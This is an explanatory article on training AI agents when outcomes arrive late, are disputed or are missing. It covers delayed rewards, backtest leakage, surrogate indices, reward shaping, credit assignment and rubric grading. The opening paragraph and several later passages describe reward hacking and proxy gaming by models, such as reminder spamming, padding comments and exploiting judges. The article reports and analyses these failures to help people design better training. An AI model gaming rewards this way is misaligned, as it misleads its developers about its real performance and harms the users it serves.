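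Falling rates do not refute the Qwen Team's claim, because the developers changed their rewards. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had decreased from one production model to the next, and it suspects that updated training environments are the reason. It also warned that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed how badly its models could misbehave. It has since added more tests, including a security exercise that, like the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, has no legitimate solution.

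## Outcomes that arrive late

An agent that forecasts next year's inflation cannot learn from the result until next year. A developer can wait, train the agent on past events with known results, reward it based on an early measurement that predicts the result, or reward it for intermediate steps. Any of these methods can also teach the agent something false.

### Waiting and filling in the reward later

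A trainer can save an agent's rollout and attach the reward later, once the outcome is known. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this every day with questions about coming events.

Each evening, the system collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses templates to turn them into yes/no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a certain day will be 84–85°F. A language model removes questions that are ambiguous, useless or sensitive, which leaves about 2,050. From these the system picks 500 that cover many subjects and overlap little. The agent makes four attempts at each question, researching it on the web and reporting a probability each time. The system stores the agent's searches, the results it read and its final answer. The next evening, it looks up the outcomes, uses each stored rollout's negative Brier score as the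 reward and updates the model with GRPO. An answer with no valid probability gets −1.

The answers don't exist when the agent makes its forecasts, so it can search the live web without finding them. But it can find other people's forecasts. Han and colleagues did not block prediction markets, and they acknowledge that market prices can give an agent a large advantage.

They trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days on two graphics processors. They then tested the original models and each day's versions on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, while the Brier score and the calibration error fell. The paper charts these gains but doesn't list exact values. On a separate benchmark with multiple-choice and numerical questions, all three models improved, and some beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search. That comparison is weak evidence,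 because the benchmark has at most 50 questions a day and GPT-5.4's score ranged from 21.7 to 47.4 over four days in May 2026.

The stored rollouts may come from an older version of the policy than the one the trainer is updating. If the trainer updates the policy once a day, the rollouts are at most one update old after a one-day delay and about 90 updates old after a 90-day delay. The trainer can correct for this as it does for other stale data, by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its original one.

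GRPO's limit on this ratio affects good and bad forecasts differently. With a 20% limit, a word in a forecast that scored well stops affecting the update once its ratio passes 1.2. If the forecast scored badly, a word above 1.2 still counts, and the update makes it less likely. As the policy changes, more words from good forecasts pass the limit, so old successes contribute less to training.

The correction works only if the trainer saves the original probabilities with each rollout. If it recalculates them from the current weights when the outcome arrives, every ratio starts at 1 and the correction doesn't account for anything that changed during the wait.

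Missing outcomes are a more immediate problem. On average, 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time. The system checks only once and discards any question without an answer, which wastes about 178 questions and 713 rollouts a day. Han and colleagues note that some of these outcomes would have become available on later days, and leave a better method to future work.

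### Why early results mislead

Discarding late outcomes can also bias what the agent learns. Suppose a trainer has 100 questions, each about whether a different event will happen by the end of a 30-day month. Thirty of the events will happen, one each day. A question resolves as yes when its event happens, but can resolve as no only when the month ends.

| Time | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Yes share of resolved questions | Yes share if "not yet" counts as no |
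|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| Day 15 | 15 | 0 | 100% | 15% |
| Day 25 | 25 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| After the deadline | 30 | 70 | 30% | 30% |

All 15 questions resolved by day 15 resolved yes, so an agent trained only on those learns to report 100%. On the full set, that answer has an average Brier score of 0.70, compared with 0.21 for the correct 30%. If every unresolved question is counted as a no, the agent learns to report 15%. This reduces the loss to about 0.23, but the forecast is still half what it should be.

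Questions about whether something will last have the opposite bias. For example, a question about whether a minister will stay in office until the end of the month can resolve early only as a no. The agent can tell the two kinds of question apart by their wording and learn a different mistake for each, so the two biases do not cancel.

Online advertisers have the same problem. Someone who clicks on an advert today may buy the product in two weeks, so a click without a purchase is not yet a failure. In 2014, Olivier Chapelle of the advertising company Criteo proposed to estimate two things together: the probability p that a click will ever lead to a purchase, and how long purchases take. If S(t) is the share of eventual purchases that are still to come after time t, then

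P(no purchase by time t) = (1 − p) + p·S(t)

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers people who will buy later. Chapelle assumed that S(t) falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on the user and the advert.

The same reasoning works for the 100 questions. Half of the events that will happen are still to come on day 15, so S is 0.5 and the chance that a question has resolved as yes by then is 0.5p. The trainer has seen 15 yeses out of 100, so it estimates p as 0.15/0.5, or 30%, which is correct. It can also work out the chance that an unresolved question will still become a yes:

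p·S / (1 − p + p·S) = 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 18%

The trainer can then give each unresolved forecast a provisional reward that weights the score for a yes at 18% and the score for a no at 82%. By day 25, S has fallen to one-sixth and the chance of a yes to about 7%.

This method works only if the estimate of the delay is right. Legislatures and companies often act just before a deadline. If only six of the 30 events happened by day 15 and the trainer still assumed an even spread, it would estimate p as 12%. Chapelle's exponential curve fits this pattern even worse, because it puts the most purchases right after the click. A trainer also needs past outcomes to estimate S, so the method helps little with a new kind of question.

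The safest rule is to train on a question only after its deadline, even if it resolved earlier. Han and colleagues largely follow this rule, since they choose questions whose outcomes should all be known on the same day. The answers their system fails to find could still cause bias, because it is often harder to confirm that something did not happen than that it did. Suppose 30% of the answers are yes, and the system fails to find 20% of the yeses but 42% of the noes. It would lose about 36% of the questions, the same share that theirs lost, and 37% of the remaining answers would be yes. The agent would learn to overestimate the probability of such events by about 7 percentage points.

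### Training on past events

A backtest avoids the wait by using events that have already resolved. The agent gets only the information that was available on an earlier date, makes its forecast, and receives the reward at once.

For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) built a backtest from dated news articles. They used only articles from before a cutoff date to write a question about a later event. Qwen3-32B, the model being trained, read earlier articles and gave a probability. A second language model, which the training did not change, read articles from after the cutoff and determined the outcome. The reward was the log score, and the researchers trained the model with GRPO, without dividing by the spread of the group's rewards.

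The 5,120 training questions had cutoff dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and all the test questions came later. The model went through the training set once, making four forecasts per question. On 293 questions written by people for Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved its score much less than training did, to 0.239.

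However, the untrained model scored only slightly better than a forecaster that answers 50% to every question, which scores 0.250. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to be less confident, which requires little knowledge of world events.

*Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026), by the same group, applies the method to much longer delays. American companies must describe their risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The researchers generated 6,109 questions from filings made in 2024 and used later filings to resolve them. One question was whether the chip-design company Ceva would announce a new or larger share buyback between November 2024 and the end of June 2025. A live system would have to wait almost eight months for that answer.

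Training improved the Brier score from 0.238 to 0.198 and cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.029. Always predicting the average rate of yeses in the training set would have scored 0.224, which is better than the untrained model. OpenAI's GPT-5 had nearly the same Brier score as the trained model, at 0.199, but a higher calibration error, at 0.081. If a company leaves an event out of its filings, the question resolves as no even though the event happened.

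OpenForesight, the training set that Chandak and colleagues built for their OpenForecaster model, is a larger collection of past questions. They started with 248,321 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025 and had a language model write three questions about each. Later stages removed most of these questions.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Three questions per article | 744,963 |
| A second model confirms that the article gives one clear answer and the question looks forward | 295,274 |
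| Keep only the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Rewrite or remove questions that reveal the answer | 150,500 |
| Remove unsuitable answer types, such as numbers | 62,279 |
| Keep only questions that resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the questions that reached the fourth stage contained the answer, even though the model was instructed to avoid this. For example, a background note mentioning "Svyrydenko's new cabinet" would have given away the answer to the question about Ukraine's new prime minister. The second model rewrote these phrases, and a simple text search caught most of the ones it missed.

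The researchers then tested how this cleaning affected training. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model a worse forecaster, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed improved its forecasts, and training on 10,000 questions with all the filters applied improved them more.

On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, the final 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times larger. Its calibration also improved on general-knowledge and science questions unrelated to forecasting.

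### How answers leak into a backtest

Leaks like those in OpenForesight's questions inflate test scores. In training they do further harm by rewarding the agent for a habit that is useless on live questions. Some leaks are harder to find because no single document contains the answer.

The way questions are selected can reveal their answers. Suppose a developer in 2026 collects questions that have already resolved, and one asks whether a country will adopt a certain law by 2030. The answer must be yes, because a no could not be known before 2030. This is another case of the early-resolution bias. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could already be confirmed.

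They also describe how some questions never get generated. If a company shuts down in 2024, newspapers write little about it in 2025, so a program that generates questions from 2025 news will rarely produce any about that company's results, even though a forecaster in 2024 could well have faced them. An agent trained on the generated set therefore sees too few companies that fail. OpenForesight has this weakness because its questions come from articles that report the outcome. Turtel and colleagues avoided it by writing questions from earlier articles, but they introduced another selection effect by discarding questions that the second model could not resolve with confidence.

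Search engines also leak later information, even when the developer restricts the dates. In examples from Paleka and colleagues, a search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 can still return results that reflect the attack on the US Capitol, and a search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 can return results that reflect the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. This happens because publishers update old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank pages partly by what later turned out to be important. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) finds that such leaks substantially inflate measured forecasting skill.

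A developer can add more barriers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four: a date filter in the search engine, a language model that removes results containing later information, date limits on every other tool, such as share-price lookups, and a block on the websites that resolve the questions. The second barrier works only if the model can recognise later information, which it cannot do when the only trace is a changed search ranking. Instead of a search engine, Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly copies of news sites and gave the model only articles from at least a month before the resolution date. Even with that gap, the articles raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points across the models they tried. However, an agent trained this way never practises searching the live web.

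The remaining source of leaks is the model's pretraining data, because hiding the news does not help if the model has already learned the outcome. Turtel and colleagues state that all their training events resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. But Qwen3's developers have not published a cutoff date, as Chandak and colleagues note. The models usually give October 2023 or June 2024 when asked, but their weights were released in April 2025, so Chandak and colleagues tested only on events from May 2025 onwards. The *Future-as-Label* test questions start in February 2025, and the SEC training questions start from filings in January 2024, so the model may have seen some of the answers in pretraining.

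The standard check for memorized outcomes compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that higher scores before the cutoff don't prove memorization, because the model also has more background knowledge about the period just before its cutoff, which legitimately improves its forecasts there. Comparing it with an older model that cannot have seen the answers doesn't separate the two effects, because the older model's background knowledge would be out of date too.

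### Rewarding an early measurement

Some outcomes take years to arrive, and there are no usable records of past cases because the agent's actions create the outcome and no earlier agent acted in the same way. In these cases, a developer can reward a proxy outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the later result. In 2019, the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang set out a careful method for this called the surrogate index.

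The method uses past cases, in which both the early measurements and the final outcome are known, to fit a model that predicts the outcome from the measurements. The analyst then applies the model to new cases, where only the early measurements are available, and compares the average predictions for people who got the treatment and people who did not. Athey and colleagues tested this on a job-training programme in California and found that employment rates from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

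The key assumption is that the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early measurements, so two people with the same early measurements have the same expected outcome whether or not they got the treatment. The relation between the early measurements and the final outcome must also be the same in the new cases as in the old ones.

Here is a case in which the first assumption fails. A company wants its support agent to increase the share of customers who renew after a year, and it uses activity in the first week as the early measurement. In past data, 60% of active customers renewed and 20% of inactive ones did. With the old agent, half of the customers were active, so 40% renewed. A new agent raises the active share to 70%, and the index predicts

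0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

But the new agent got people to log in by sending them constant reminders, which many found annoying. Only 50% of active customers now renew, and 10% of inactive ones. The true renewal rate is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%

The index shows a gain of 8 percentage points, but the company has actually lost 2. The company will not find out about the loss for a year, and in the meantime training will keep reinforcing the reminders.

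Unlike a job-training programme, an agent in training changes to improve its index. Every update favours actions that raise the early measurement, even if they do nothing for the final outcome or harm it, so the assumption becomes less safe as training continues. More early measurements help, because a record of complaints or muted notifications would have revealed the annoyance. The developer can also keep following earlier customers and refit the index as their final outcomes arrive, though each correction comes a year late.

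For forecasts, a market price can serve as the early measurement. A question that resolves next year may have a price next week, and the agent's reward can be the negative squared difference between its forecast and that price. If prices are right on average, the agent still does best by reporting the true probability, and the reward is much less noisy, as Levy argued. For an event with a 70% chance, the final outcome has a variance of 0.21. A price that typically moves by 3 percentage points in a week has a variance of 0.0009, over 200 times smaller. This resembles Sutton's temporal-difference learning, in which a later prediction replaces the final result.

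Prices can be wrong for a long time, especially in markets with few traders, and an agent trained on them learns their errors. An agent with web access can also look up today's price. If next week's price will probably be within a few points of it, copying today's price earns almost the full reward, so research adds very little. A developer who uses prices as rewards therefore has to hide them from the agent, and still needs final outcomes to find out whether the agent can forecast better than the market.

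### Giving credit to intermediate steps

Delay also occurs within a single attempt. An agent may make its decisive mistake at step 3 and fail the test at step 60. The test takes a second, but the trainer has to work out which of the 60 steps caused the failure, a problem called credit assignment. Ordinary GRPO gives every step the same advantage, so it doesn't identify which one caused the failure.

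The oldest remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step between the action and the reward. With γ at 0.95, an action 10 steps before a success gets 60% of the reward, and an action 60 steps before it gets about 5%. This suits tasks in which recent actions matter most, but if the agent succeeded because it opened the right file at the start, nearly all the credit goes to the wrong steps.

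A developer can instead add a reward for progress, but if the reward is poorly designed, the agent may repeat the same steps to keep collecting it. In a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. A coding agent with a bonus for each newly passing test could similarly break and fix the same test repeatedly.

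Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The developer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it looks. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is the share of tests that pass and γ is 1. Going from two to five passing tests out of ten earns 0.3, and breaking those three loses 0.3, so going back and forth earns nothing. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change that number, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best, as Ng and colleagues proved in 1999.

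Their guarantee covers which policy is best, not how fast the agent learns it. A misleading potential can slow training, since the agent has to unlearn what it learned from the early rewards. The method also doesn't help a trainer that adds up all the rewards in an attempt before comparing attempts, as basic GRPO does. Every attempt at a task starts from the same state, so when γ is 1 each attempt gets the same extra total, and subtracting the group's average removes it. The method helps only if the trainer assigns credit step by step.

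If the developer doesn't know how promising each state is, a model can learn it. One method trains a reward model on steps that people have labelled as good or bad. Another continues the task several times from the states before and after a step and compares the success rates. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* that labels are expensive and the agent can exploit the reward model, while repeated continuations multiply the computation needed. For an attempt with 50 steps, eight continuations from each step would add 400 partial attempts.

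Wang and colleagues use milestones that software can detect. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, these include picking up an object or heating it. Their method, BEACON, splits each attempt into segments at the milestones and rewards the steps that led to each milestone, with more credit for the steps closest to it. It then compares these rewards only among attempts that reached the same milestone and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage. An agent that finds and heats an egg but puts it in the wrong place still gets credit for finding and heating it.

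A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with BEACON succeeded 92.9% of the time on tasks that need more than seven steps, compared with 53.5% for GRPO and 79.5% for GiGPO, an earlier method that compares steps taken from identical states. During GRPO training, 39–47% of attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task, and GRPO gave them no reward. A larger model trained with BEACON scored 90.0% on the same tasks, slightly below the smaller one, so differences of a few points probably mean little. Milestones are obvious in simulated kitchens but often aren't in research or software design. The milestone rewards also lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping, so an agent could learn to prefer reaching milestones to finishing the task.

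In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) identify useful steps by looking back at successful attempts. Their method, HPO, converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that two differently worded searches for the same fact count as similar. Steps that resemble those in successful attempts get more credit. With HPO, a 3-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching averaged 39.2% across seven benchmarks, up from 34.7% with GRPO. In TextCraft, a crafting game, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 93% of the time with HPO, 87% with GRPO and 89% with PPO. HPO's extra calculations added less than 1% to the training time.

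In one of their experiments, they removed the final reward and trained the model only on the step credit, which came from successful attempts collected earlier. The result was only slightly worse. A developer with an archive of judged attempts could therefore keep training while new outcomes are pending. However, a step can resemble those in successful attempts without helping the task succeed. A habit common in successful attempts earns credit even if it contributes nothing, and a command that deletes the wrong file can look much like one that doesn't.

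PPO's second network, the critic, already predicts rewards during an attempt, and its predictions could in principle show which steps helped. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Outcomes to Steps* by trying several actions from the same point, continuing many times from each, and checking whether the critic ranked the actions in the order of their results. The ranking was fairly accurate near the end of a task but close to chance far from the end, where help with credit assignment matters most.

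SCALE, the paper's own method, adds a direct prediction of whether the attempt will succeed. If a step raises the predicted chance from 40% to 55%, its immediate credit is +0.15, and later changes in the prediction also count, with less weight. SCALE weights this credit by how reliable the critic's predictions are. If half of the attempts succeed, always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A critic that scores 0.15 and is right on average has its credit weighted by about 0.16, while a critic no better than the constant prediction gets no weight. SCALE did better than the other training methods in most tests across five benchmarks and three models, by up to 4.1 percentage points in success rate. The modest gain fits the finding about critics, since the new predictions for early steps also have to be learned from distant outcomes.

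### Matching the response to the delay

| Delay | Suitable response | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps within an attempt, then a quick check | Credit for intermediate steps | Detectable milestones, or a reliable prediction of success |
| Hours to a few days | Store the rollouts and wait | A steady supply of outcomes, and saved token probabilities |
| Weeks to months | Backtests, checked against live questions | A dated archive of events that the model has not seen |
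| Years, with similar past cases | A surrogate index, refitted as outcomes arrive | Early measurements that capture every important effect |
| Years, without similar cases | Judgements of the work itself, for example with a rubric | A judge who can recognise good work before the result is known |

A clean backtest question has to start after the model's training data end and must already have resolved, so it can't run for longer than the time since the data ended. If the data end in July 2026, a developer in October can use questions that run for at most three months. To train on one-year questions, the developer has to start from a model whose data ended at least a year ago, and then hope that what it learns carries over to a newer one.

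Waiting for outcomes becomes less attractive as the delay grows, because the policy moves further from the one that made the forecasts. The developer can update the policy more slowly or get more training from each outcome, as AlphaBet does by forecasting the same event on several dates.

Waiting for outcomes and backtesting work well together. A backtest can supply thousands of questions at once, and a few hundred live questions are enough to check a large gain. If an agent improves in the backtest but not on live questions of the same kind, leakage is a likely cause. The live questions have to run for as long as the ones the agent trained on, so if those took months to resolve, this check will take months too.

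## Outcomes that are unclear, disputed or missing

Waiting for an outcome helps only if it eventually shows how well the agent did. Sometimes the deadline passes and people still disagree about what happened, or the task never had a single right answer. A trainer then has to decide whether to reward the attempt at all, and whose judgement to use.

### Why an outcome can stay unclear

The rule for resolving a question may have two readings. Mint's *How a student's surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* describes a case from June 2026. Polymarket had offered contracts that would pay if Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, sold any by 31 May. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed that it had sold some the previous week. Trading was still open, so Hunter Guo, a 20-year-old student, bought thousands of "yes" contracts. Polymarket then explained in a note that news of the sale had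 to be out by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May. Guo, who had read the question as being about the date of the sale, lost $35,000.

An agent that had forecast a 90% chance of yes would have a Brier score of 0.01 on Guo's reading and 0.81 on Polymarket's. Training on Polymarket's ruling would discourage the reasoning behind that forecast, even though the agent was right about what the company did.

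Sources can conflict even when the rule is clear. Two agencies may publish different death tolls for the same earthquake, one above the question's threshold and one below it. Naming a source in advance settles which figure counts, though that figure may still be wrong. A question can also have no answer because the event never takes place, as when it asks who will win a football match and a storm cancels the match.

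A user's reaction can have several causes. Someone who repeats a question may be unhappy with the answer or may have lost it, and someone who says nothing may be satisfied or may have given up. More evidence could settle what the user thought, but not which of two good letters to a patient is correct, because that kind of task has no single correct answer.

### Clearer rules, voided cases and more judges

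An ambiguity is easiest to remove before the agent makes its forecast. The bitcoin question could have asked whether Strategy would publicly disclose a sale by 11:59 p.m. on 31 May. That version would be clear to resolve, but the answer would depend partly on how quickly the company announces a sale, which is probably not what a user wants to know. Careful drafting also takes time and still misses problems, since the best model Wen and colleagues tested could hardly predict disputes from a question's wording. Clarifying the rule after the forecast is worse, because the reward is then based on a question the agent was not asked.

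A developer can instead void an unclear case, which means leaving it out of training. Suppose a question has probability v of a clear yes and n of a clear no, and the developer voids it otherwise. A forecast of p then earns an average of −v(1 − p)² − np² under the negative Brier score, and the best forecast is

p = v / (v + n)

If a developer voids questions about cancelled matches, the agent learns to estimate the chance that a team wins if the match takes place, which may be exactly what the developer wants. In other cases, voiding introduces a bias. Suppose 100 questions ask whether two sides will agree a ceasefire by a certain date. Twenty end in a clear agreement, 60 in no agreement, and 20 in a partial truce that people argue about. If the developer voids the partial truces, the agent learns to report 25%, which is 20 of the remaining 80. If a careful panel would have accepted 15 of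 the partial truces as ceasefires, the right figure is 35%. Voiding can also reward an agent for making its failures impossible to grade, as happened with Composer's broken tool calls.

Using several judges costs more per case. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when they err independently, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same mistakes.

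Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among holders of tokens from a service called UMA, and those with more tokens get more votes. One dispute was about whether Israel's truce with the Lebanese government counted as a ceasefire with Hezbollah. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over a year, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest holders had more than half the votes. The foundation that oversees UMA says it has seen no credible evidence of manipulation. But UMA also fines people who vote with the minority, which gives voters a reason to follow the crowd even when they read the rules differently, so the vote contains less independent judgement than the number of voters suggests.

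A human audit of a sample can show how often the judges are wrong. It makes sense to check a larger share of the disputed cases, but the developer then has to weight the results. Suppose the judges disagree on 500 of 10,000 questions, and a person checks 100 of those and 100 of the rest. If 30 of the disputed verdicts and 2 of the others are wrong, the estimated error rate is

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%

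The raw count of 32 errors in 200 would have given an error rate of 16%. At the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues report, this audit would take about 43 hours. The audit corrects only the verdicts that the person checked, although the trainer can use the estimated error rate to correct the remaining rewards on average. An audit also can't resolve a rule that can be read two ways, because the auditor has to choose a reading too.

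### Scoring a forecast against a doubtful outcome

A trainer can keep a doubtful case by giving it a soft label, which is a probability that the outcome was yes. If the judges put 70% on yes, the forecast earns 0.7 times its score under yes plus 0.3 times its score under no. With the negative Brier score, a forecast of p earns

R = −0.7(1 − p)² − 0.3p² = −(p − 0.7)² − 0.21

The best forecast is therefore 70%, which scores −0.21. Forecasts of 60% and 80% both score −0.22, and a forecast of 100% scores −0.30. If the trainer had rounded the judges' 70% up to a yes, a forecast of 100% would have scored highest.

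This reward is right if the judges' 70% is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases they label this way really were yes. For example, suppose a weather station fails on the day in question, and past records show that the temperature there was above the threshold 70% of the time when nearby stations gave similar readings. A soft label of 70% then gives the same average reward as the missing reading would have, with less random variation. The judges also need to know at least as much as the agent. Under the Brier score, the agent's best forecast is the average label it expects from the judges, so an agent that knows more than they do scores best by predicting their opinion.

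A soft label of 70% makes an error look like uncertainty only if the judges' split comes from a mistake. Suppose a rule clearly states that a company must disclose a sale by the deadline, and seven of ten model judges overlook this. The outcome is a definite no, but the soft label trains the agent to report 70%. The share of judges who vote yes is not necessarily the probability of a yes, because ten copies of one model could all make the same mistake. If people audit a sample of the cases labelled 70% and find that only 40% were yes, the trainer should use 40% as the label instead.

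When a rule can reasonably be read two ways, a 70% forecast can only be the chance that whoever settles the question will rule yes, because there is no hidden fact for it to describe. An agent that trades on Polymarket needs to predict that ruling, because it determines who gets paid. For an agent that answers questions about the world, it is better to split the question in two: whether Strategy sold bitcoin by 31 May, which it did, and whether it disclosed the sale by then, which it did not.

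### Learning from what users say next

User reactions are plentiful but hard to interpret. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, first published March 2026) uses a language model to interpret them when training the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. A judge model scores each of the agent's actions as +1 (good), −1 (bad) or 0 (neutral) based on what came next, such as the user's reply, a tool's output or a change on the screen. For example, a passing test counts as good, and a user who asks again counts as dissatisfied. The trainer can run the judge several times and use the majority score as the reward.

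A user's reply sometimes shows what the agent should have done instead, which a bad vote does not. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns this into a short hint. The trainer adds the hint to the original request, and the same model recalculates the probabilities of the tokens it could have written. The update pushes each token's probability in the direction the hint moved it. The size of the push depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probabilities with and without the hint. If the hint raises the probability from 20% to 40%, the logarithm is ln 2, or about 0.69. In the tests with personal assistants, the trainer capped this number at 1, so a hint that made a token ten times as likely counted no more than one that made it about 2.7 times as likely.

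In these tests, a larger language model stood in for real users. It played a student who wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. None of them stated their preference in the opening message. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first reply to meet the preference three times in a row. The table gives the averages over the three users and five trials.

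| Method | Sessions, one model trained on all three users | Sessions, a separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and corrections | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Corrections only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores memories and does no training | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a similar system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining votes and corrections was faster than using either alone, but with a separate model for each user, the combination was no faster than storing notes about the user's preferences. Poorly chosen hints removed the benefit of corrections. With a larger model, choosing hints at random took 16.1 sessions, compared with 15.8 for votes alone. Choosing the hint that best fitted what the model was already likely to write took about 12.5.

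The tests do not show that the judge can interpret an ambiguous reaction, because the simulated users had simple preferences and the student asked for revisions whenever a reply fell short. A program could have checked these preferences by looking for bold text, counting tokens or searching for phrases such as "well done!". The session count also did not depend on whether the homework or grading was correct. An agent could have satisfied the teaching assistant by padding its comments to 100 tokens.

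Wang and colleagues also added the judge's votes to checked outcomes on longer tasks. In the revised version of their paper, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that used tools to solve mathematics problems. It rose from 0.31 to 0.33 for an agent that operated a graphical interface, but that agent was tested on tasks it had trained on. The first version of the paper had a larger gain for the tool-using agent, from 0.17 to 0.30, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*. The researchers warn that misleading corrections could poison a model that learns from its users, and that its weights may store private information.

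### Grading with a rubric

A rubric replaces the vague question of whether an answer is good with a list of narrower questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, about 20,000 of each. For each question, a stronger language model read a reference answer, wrote a rubric of usually seven or eight criteria, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

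One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the total need is 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, for the formula and the safe dose. Three important ones cover the reason for a partial dose, the steps of the calculation and the patient's data. The rubric also has an optional criterion and a pitfall about the risk of overcorrection.

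In one version of the method, a judge model checks each criterion separately, and the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. The weight wⱼ is 1 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall that the answer avoids. The weights for the bicarbonate question add up to 5.3. Suppose an answer gets the calculation right but recommends all 780 at once, with no warning. It fails on the safe dose, the reason for a partial dose and the pitfall, which together have a weight of 2.6. It still earns 2.7/5.3, or 0.51, so potentially harmful advice gets half the full reward.

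In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This did better overall, but the marks are harder to explain. The researchers compared it with other training methods on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
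| A mark from 1 to 10, without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A mark based on comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A mark based on a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A mark based on a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A mark based on a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by about as much as giving it a rubric written without one. The best result used both, so a large part of a rubric's value seems to come from the expert knowledge behind it. The importance labels mattered less; in a separate comparison, rubrics without them scored 38.8% and full rubrics scored 37.2%.

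HealthBench is a favourable test for the rubric method because it also grades answers with rubrics. The same judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, graded answers in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned which answers that judge scores highly. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, training with rubrics produced scores up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training with marks given without a rubric or reference answer. On HealthBench, the relative gain was up to 31%.

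Rubrics can also add to a reward that a program checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning behind correct mathematical answers. It also cites a study in which combining program-checked rewards with rubric rewards worked better than either alone.

All these methods depend on the judge. Gunjal and colleagues tested judges of different sizes on pairs of answers, one that medical practitioners had approved and one that the researchers had made worse. Rubrics helped every judge choose the better answer, and helped small judges the most. When the researchers trained models with different judges, the final scores ranged from 0.250 to 0.279 with rubrics and from 0.220 to 0.254 without them.

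However, deliberate damage may be easier to spot than the faults that appear in training. Model judges seem least reliable on disputed cases, where developers most need them. The best judge in *VerifyBench* was far less accurate on answers that models disagreed about than on ordinary ones. Every model that Wen and colleagues tested gave a different answer from the ruling on at least a tenth of disputed Polymarket questions.

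### Judging a forecast before the outcome

A rubric can also supply a reward before an event resolves. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for how it researches a question, without using the outcome. The agent works in segments, and at the end of each one it writes a summary of its evidence, its current probabilities and what it still needs to find out. The software then clears the raw search results from the agent's context.

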